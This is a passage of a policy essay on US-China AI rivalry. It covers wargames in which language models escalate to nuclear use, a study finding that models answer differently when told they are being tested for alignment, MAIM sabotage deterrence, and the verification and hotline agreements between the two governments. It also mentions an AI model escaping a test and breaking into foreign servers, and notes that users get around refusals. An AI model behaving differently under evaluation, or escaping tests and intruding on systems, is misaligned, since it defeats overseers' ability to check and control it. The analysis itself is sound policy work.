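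GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time, partly because its rivals had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was far ahead with a turn to go and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Payne's deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a government that tested a model only in crises without a deadline could badly misjudge how it would behave under one.

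The 95% figure has also misled people. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) says models reached for nuclear weapons 95% of the time, and calls a newspaper headline accurate for saying that models were more willing than people to start a nuclear war. But the figure is the share of games with at least one tactical nuclear use. The models made about 31 choices per game, so if each choice independently had a 9% chance of being tactical nuclear use, the figure would be about 95%. No people played, so the experiment can't compare models with human players. History offers some comparison, since no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but few leaders have faced anything like Payne's scenarios.

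### Are the models only playing a part?

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They attribute the escalation to the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the data.

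Payne's instructions probably contributed too, and some of what looks like strategic personality may be a model following them. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini's written reasoning then presented its erratic play as a deliberate use of that reputation. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude's reasoning repeated this as a reason to press its advantage.

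League and Dawson tested a looser design, also with AI players. Two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, faced a military crisis over a border, and the models could make any move and set their own aims. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

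They suspect that goals matter more than any built-in tendency to escalate, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game also left moves open and at first set no goals, unlike Payne's, so they can't tell which difference produced the calmer results. The games in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* were less extreme than Payne's as well. Models usually kept nuclear use limited, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining, whereas every one of Payne's games had a winner.

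I think the role-playing objection is strong against using these games to predict what a model would do unprompted. It is weaker against the worry about models as advisers, because a government would probably also tell its model which side it is on and give it a goal. "Settle this on our terms" is a fairly ordinary instruction. The objection about lists is also weaker here, because staffs often give leaders a short list of options, as they do in RAND's exercises, and a model that picks badly from a list would be a real problem.

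Another problem is that models may behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country that was considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt rated the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each as high or low. The models scored their willingness to order the war from 0 to 100.

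The average score was 20.7, so the models were mostly reluctant. When Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the models "are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3 and all 20 became less willing. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of them, but after the addition civilian deaths were the most important for 12. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive, and had no human group for comparison. Still, a government can't assume that an AI adviser that passed a safety test it was told about will weigh a real war the same way.

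Testers could also make the opposite error if a model escalates because it can tell that it is in a game and that nobody will die. Language may also matter. Payne ran every game in English, but a Chinese official would probably consult a model in Chinese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asks whether the cultural associations of a language such as Japanese could make models more restrained.

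Researchers could settle some of this fairly easily. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options as people in simulations originally meant for human training, so the two can be compared fairly. Applying that method to Payne's crises would require four versions of each game, with and without an assigned goal and with and without a list of options. If the newest models still used nuclear weapons when they had neither a goal nor a list, and experienced officials in the same position did not, it would be much harder to attribute the models' choices to the design of the games.

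## Deterrence by sabotage, reassurance and the agreements so far

Strategists disagree about whether threats or promises would better keep the AI competition from turning violent. A threat of sabotage could deter a bid for dominance, but it would also make each side watch the other for a reason to attack. A promise of restraint is safer but hard to believe, because the country that makes it may later be much stronger and have a different government. Washington and Beijing have adopted neither approach. They have agreed in writing to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to talk about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have gone further on military AI only in spoken statements.

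### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

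The clearest trigger for sabotage is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. Suppose a state ran 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this only made overall progress ten times faster, the state would get through a decade of AI development in a year. Its rivals would be in danger whether it lost control of the resulting AI or kept control and used it against them. But the trigger is a matter of judgement, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

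A rival could start with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The next step would be missile strikes, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary, and the last would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect stability because an AI project is easier to attack than to protect. Data centres above ground can't withstand modern missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. A government that expects to lose its investment has little reason to start the project. They argue that this deterrence works without a treaty, as long as governments recognise the situation they are in.

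Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to maintain the standoff. Governments could agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. They could also build data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish an ordinary chatbot service from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will postpone superintelligence and push governments to find ways to verify each other's restraint, but they don't want it to last for decades.

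All this assumes that both countries can sabotage each other by fairly mild means. The best American models are much better at hacking than the best Chinese ones, at least in public tests. If American companies used that advantage to secure their networks, China might have to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing.

### Objections to MAIM

Michael Mazarr of RAND makes the fullest case against MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, drawing partly on an earlier essay he wrote with two colleagues. He doubts that anyone could say when to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and no single step would justify a war. The intelligence recursion, when AI replaces human researchers, may not provide a clear line either. AI already assists with more and more of the research, and a rival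 might not notice when people were no longer needed.

Poor intelligence makes the problem worse. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres, one of which houses a forbidden project. Suppose also that its rival's spies would recognise that project 90% of the time, but would mistake each ordinary data centre for a forbidden one 5% of the time. On average they would raise between three and four alarms, and almost three-quarters of those would be false. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on and that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Inspections would help, but a government that lets its rival's inspectors into its best data centres has already agreed to substantial cooperation, which the threat was meant to replace.

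Mazarr also thinks the threat lacks credibility, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM have a better answer to this objection, which is that a saboteur would need to stop one project rather than destroy an industry, and a cyberattack might be enough. A harder problem is that sabotage usually only delays a project, so the saboteur would have to keep repeating it.

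A state could also try to build superintelligence before anyone stopped it, and then use it to block the attack. In that case, MAIM would encourage states to rush. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rivals could act early, even while a data centre was under construction. But a government that acted earlier would have weaker evidence and might attack a harmless project, though it might be too late if it waited for proof.

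Mazarr's most serious objection is the risk of escalation. He and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides study each other's laboratories with near paranoia. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence relied on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which gave both a reason to wait, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to attack first.

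The proposed remedy is an escalation ladder that both sides understand, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a laboratory for the start of a war. That would help with open attacks but not secret ones. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training an AI model is unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. For the same reason, a laboratory whose training run failed through bad luck might blame a foreign government.

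MAIM's defenders also doubt the alternatives. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". The original paper argues that a treaty nobody can verify would be ineffective, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own, and that states will break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. Both arguments are reasonable, and MAIM may well describe what frightened governments would do. It is less convincing as a policy for them to announce, because the announcement would give rivals reason to prepare for attack.

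### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to gather better intelligence about Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all build resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and keep working. Stronger cybersecurity and plans for operating during blackouts would protect the country from terrorists and runaway AI as well as from China. He calls the combination Resilient Equilibrium.

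Mazarr's plan conflicts with MAIM most sharply over data centres. He wants Washington to disperse, conceal and harden them so that nobody gains by attacking, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable to deter anyone from building a superintelligence in one. Hardening lowers an attacker's chance of success (*p* in the attack inequality), but it could also lower the value of peace (*V*) if the rival takes it as proof that a bid for dominance has begun. Hardening therefore seems safest while the two countries are closely matched and neither expects the other to pull decisively ahead. Concealment is harder to justify, because a country can't hide its data centres and also reassure a rival about what is inside them.

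Much also depends on Mazarr's expectation that the change will be gradual, but the pace of AI progress in 2026 counts against it. His narrower point, that discoveries take years to become weapons and factories, has held up better. He accepts that leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as the facts, and that crossing a single dramatic threshold could change those beliefs.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. It proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new Chinese weapons that AI makes possible. The aim is for the United States to survive the arrival of AGI and keep its options open afterwards, whichever country develops it first. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it.

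A country can do most of this without trusting anyone. If coming second no longer means subjugation, a government has less reason to attack a rival that is pulling ahead. The same reasoning applies to Beijing. If Americans want China not to attack out of fear, they should want China to be able to withstand an American breakthrough too, for instance by keeping a nuclear deterrent that survives it.

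### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to end their independence. Restraint in the paper's sense requires the United States to give up only the option of trampling, in return for a lower risk of war. It would not have to slow down or share its technology.

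A bare promise is easy to make, so a government that planned to break it would make it too. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. A loss can make a promise believable only if the government avoids or recovers it by keeping its word.

Patell and Guest adapt a model from Fearon to show this. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and China can't tell which. The United States sends a signal, and China decides whether to launch a preventive war. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. In an invented example, an aggressive American government would gain 100 points by using that advantage against China. The table compares a 120-point penalty for breaking a promise not to do so with giving up 120 points in advance to show good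 faith.

| An aggressive government's result | Penalty for breaking the promise | Money spent in advance |
|---|---|---|
| It tramples China | 100 − 120 = −20 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| It holds back | 0 | −120 |
| Its choice | Hold back | Trample |

The penalty deters even an aggressive government from breaking its word, but only if it is larger than the whole gain from doing so. With a gain of 100 points, a 50-point penalty would still leave a profit of 50. Money the government spends in advance does not deter it, because that money is lost whatever it does next.

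Spending in advance doesn't reveal good intentions either, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend more than a restrained one. If a preventive war would leave the United States 30 points worse off, a restrained government would give up to 30 points to avoid it. An aggressive government would give up to 130, because peace would also give it the chance to trample China, worth another 100. The same is true of expenses a government commits to covering later regardless of its conduct, such as the upkeep of a military base.

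Breaking a public promise usually damages a leader's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough of a deterrent. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a country that could dominate them. Promises that bind a country today may hardly matter to it after AI has made it far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

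The type shift problem is that a country's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. For example, President Obama agreed in 2015 to ease sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, but his successor, Donald Trump, abandoned the deal in 2018. Chinese leaders could believe everything Trump tells them about AI and still worry about the president who takes office in January 2029.

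These problems are worst if China is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain, so modest reassurance might be enough. Suppose China would lose 100 points if it were trampled and 30 points if it fought a preventive war that reliably prevented trampling. It would then attack if it put the chance of trampling above 30%. If China sees a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that America would get it and a 60% chance that America would use it, the combined chance is about 34%, so it would attack. If reassurance lowered the last figure to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 28% and China would not attack.

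### Removing the option

A government could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or AI that refuses to help dominate them even when the president asks.

Developers can't yet do either reliably. Users regularly find ways around an AI system's refusals. A system that can't design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that lead to them, and a well-behaved system might help build a successor without its limits. Locking principles into every future generation of AI would also be dangerous, because people might need to correct a mistake or someone might lock in bad principles.

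Some of the paper's other ideas are closer to ordinary policy. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including one that uses AI in place of soldiers. The Trump administration held that it needed no approval from Congress to bomb Iran in 2025, so Beijing would see little restraint in the present rules. Reforming them could help, though members of Congress have lately been more hawkish on China than the president.

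More speculatively, the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States trampled a rival, the host could destroy the chips. This penalty wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of America, but it might have to be enormous, and an aggressive superpower could seize the chips as it attacked. Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack could also reassure a rival, but only if they made up much of the American arsenal and neither side could trick their sensors. Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to such measures today.

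### Why AI is hard to verify

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a trade-off that affects every arms control agreement. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may reveal secrets their own government can exploit. The trade-off is mild if the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and few other parts of the economy use the technology. Satellites can count missile silos, for example, because a silo has no civilian purpose.

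Limits on military AI would be hard to verify because the same model could plan both deliveries and air strikes. Inspectors would have to go inside companies and military headquarters to see how people use it.

A foreclosure guarantee would be especially hard to check. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would need to know that America's known AI systems were harmless and that America had no secret ones. Anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse, so inspectors would also have to confirm that nobody had altered the known systems since the last visit.

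Counting chips is more promising than judging how people use them. An agreement that capped the computing power in any one project would not require inspectors to tell military AI from civilian AI. But it would restrict profitable commercial work, and the cap would need to fall as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector might one day examine a facility and report only whether it complied. Both governments would first have to trust the inspector, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

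### What the governments have put in writing

The official record is short, and part of it rests on what one side said afterwards.

| Date | Understanding | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts |
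| September 2026 | A future memorandum on military crisis communication | China's written account |
| November 2026 | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI | Scott Bessent's remarks |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the nuclear statement in Lima, Peru. It requires only that a person make the final decision, so AI may still assess missile warnings and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act could comply and still rely on an incorrect AI assessment. The statement also created no way to verify compliance.

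American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, when the Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the next talks as the first under the Trump administration. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that they took place just before the September summit, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. AI had joined the agenda through the trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed it among consultations on economic and trade issues. Discussing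 AI there may have made agreement easier, but economic officials don't control either country's weapons or hackers.

The two written accounts of the September summit match closely on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House used almost the same words, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but wrote "super intelligence" instead of AI. It also described the dialogue as already established and promised the next exchange "by" November, while Xinhua wrote "in" November. More importantly, neither account defines an incident, names the officials who would answer a call or requires anyone to make one.

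Xinhua adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because it would involve the people who command ships and aircraft. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thinks the emphasis on working-level contacts shows a wish to make stability more durable. If he is right, these contacts would make the calm depend less on the friendship between Trump and Xi.

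### What they have only said

The November understandings are much less certain. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account did call for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that phrase is not specific to military AI.

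The understanding's scope is unclear too. Bessent's version covers every military decision that uses AI, which would include choosing a supply route. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says it applies to major decisions and notes that neither government has explained how it would work. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target, or by pressing a button once and letting a swarm of drones choose the targets. Inspectors would struggle to tell which kind of weapon they were looking at, because a software update might turn one into the other overnight.

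Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer, since the phrase could mean rules for weapons, tests for new models or steps to keep AI from terrorists. Chinese officials have not published a matching list, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". That plan could eventually include some written guardrails.

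*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that the two countries don't even agree on what "strategic stability" means. In American nuclear strategy, the term usually means that neither side can gain by striking first. Xinhua applies it to the whole relationship and bases it on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Beijing could therefore regard a new chip restriction as a breach of strategic stability, even if Washington considered the two unrelated.

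### Which problem each measure addresses

Governments can blunder into war because they lack information, can't trust each other's promises, misread signals or face pressure at home. No available measure addresses all four causes.

| Measure | What it could help with | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Broken promises, by replacing trust with a threat | Makes false alarms more dangerous |
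| Resilience and Rideout | Broken promises, by making them less costly to the victim | Preparations may look hostile |
| Pledges and costly signals | Hidden intentions | Power and governments change |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Broken promises, by removing the option | Nobody can yet verify them |
| AI dialogue | Missing information about risks both sides fear | Each side still gains by hiding its strength |
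| Incident channel and military memorandum | Misread signals | Someone has to answer and be believed |
| Human control of weapons | Accidents and hasty machine decisions | Leaders can make the same mistakes |
| "Joint guardrails" | Pressure at home, by giving officials permission to cooperate | Has no agreed content |

The incident channel is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed to so far. Suppose an American AI model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into Chinese servers. Beijing might think the American government had attacked. A quick call could explain the accident, but it would prove little without technical records, because a government that had attacked would also claim it was an accident.

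A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. General Milley's call to reassure his Chinese counterpart in 2020 did go through. If both sides regularly used the channel for minor incidents, they would be more likely to use it in a serious one.

The written agreements don't address the commitment problem, because they don't limit how capable either country's AI may become or what either country may do with a decisive lead. This omission seems tolerable while both leaders expect to do well from the competition. If one of them came to expect subjugation, he could use a hotline to ask for reassurance, but it would give him no reason to believe the answer.

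### Whether talks buy time for a rival

Some sceptics think negotiation mainly helps whichever side is using it to catch up. Trump made a version of this argument when he said that a country in the lead shouldn't open its AI to others. American hawks fear that Beijing will talk about safety while it smuggles chips and copies American models. Chinese commentators suspect that Americans want to freeze the race while they are winning it.

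Patell and Guest's model gives this worry a sound basis, since an aggressive government has every reason to feign restraint until it is strong enough to stop. The worry is harder to apply to the agreements so far, because an incident channel doesn't slow American research or give China chips. The talks also haven't stopped Washington from tightening export controls, as the rule on foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

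The sceptics would have a much stronger case against a deal that gave China something the United States could not take back in return for a promise. If Washington sold China its newest chips in return for a pledge not to build superintelligence, Beijing could break the pledge and keep the chips. Rented computing power would be a safer concession, because the United States could cut it off if China broke the pledge. That would give China a continuing reason to comply, though Beijing's refusal of many of the H200 chips suggests it would be wary of depending on a supply Washington could end.
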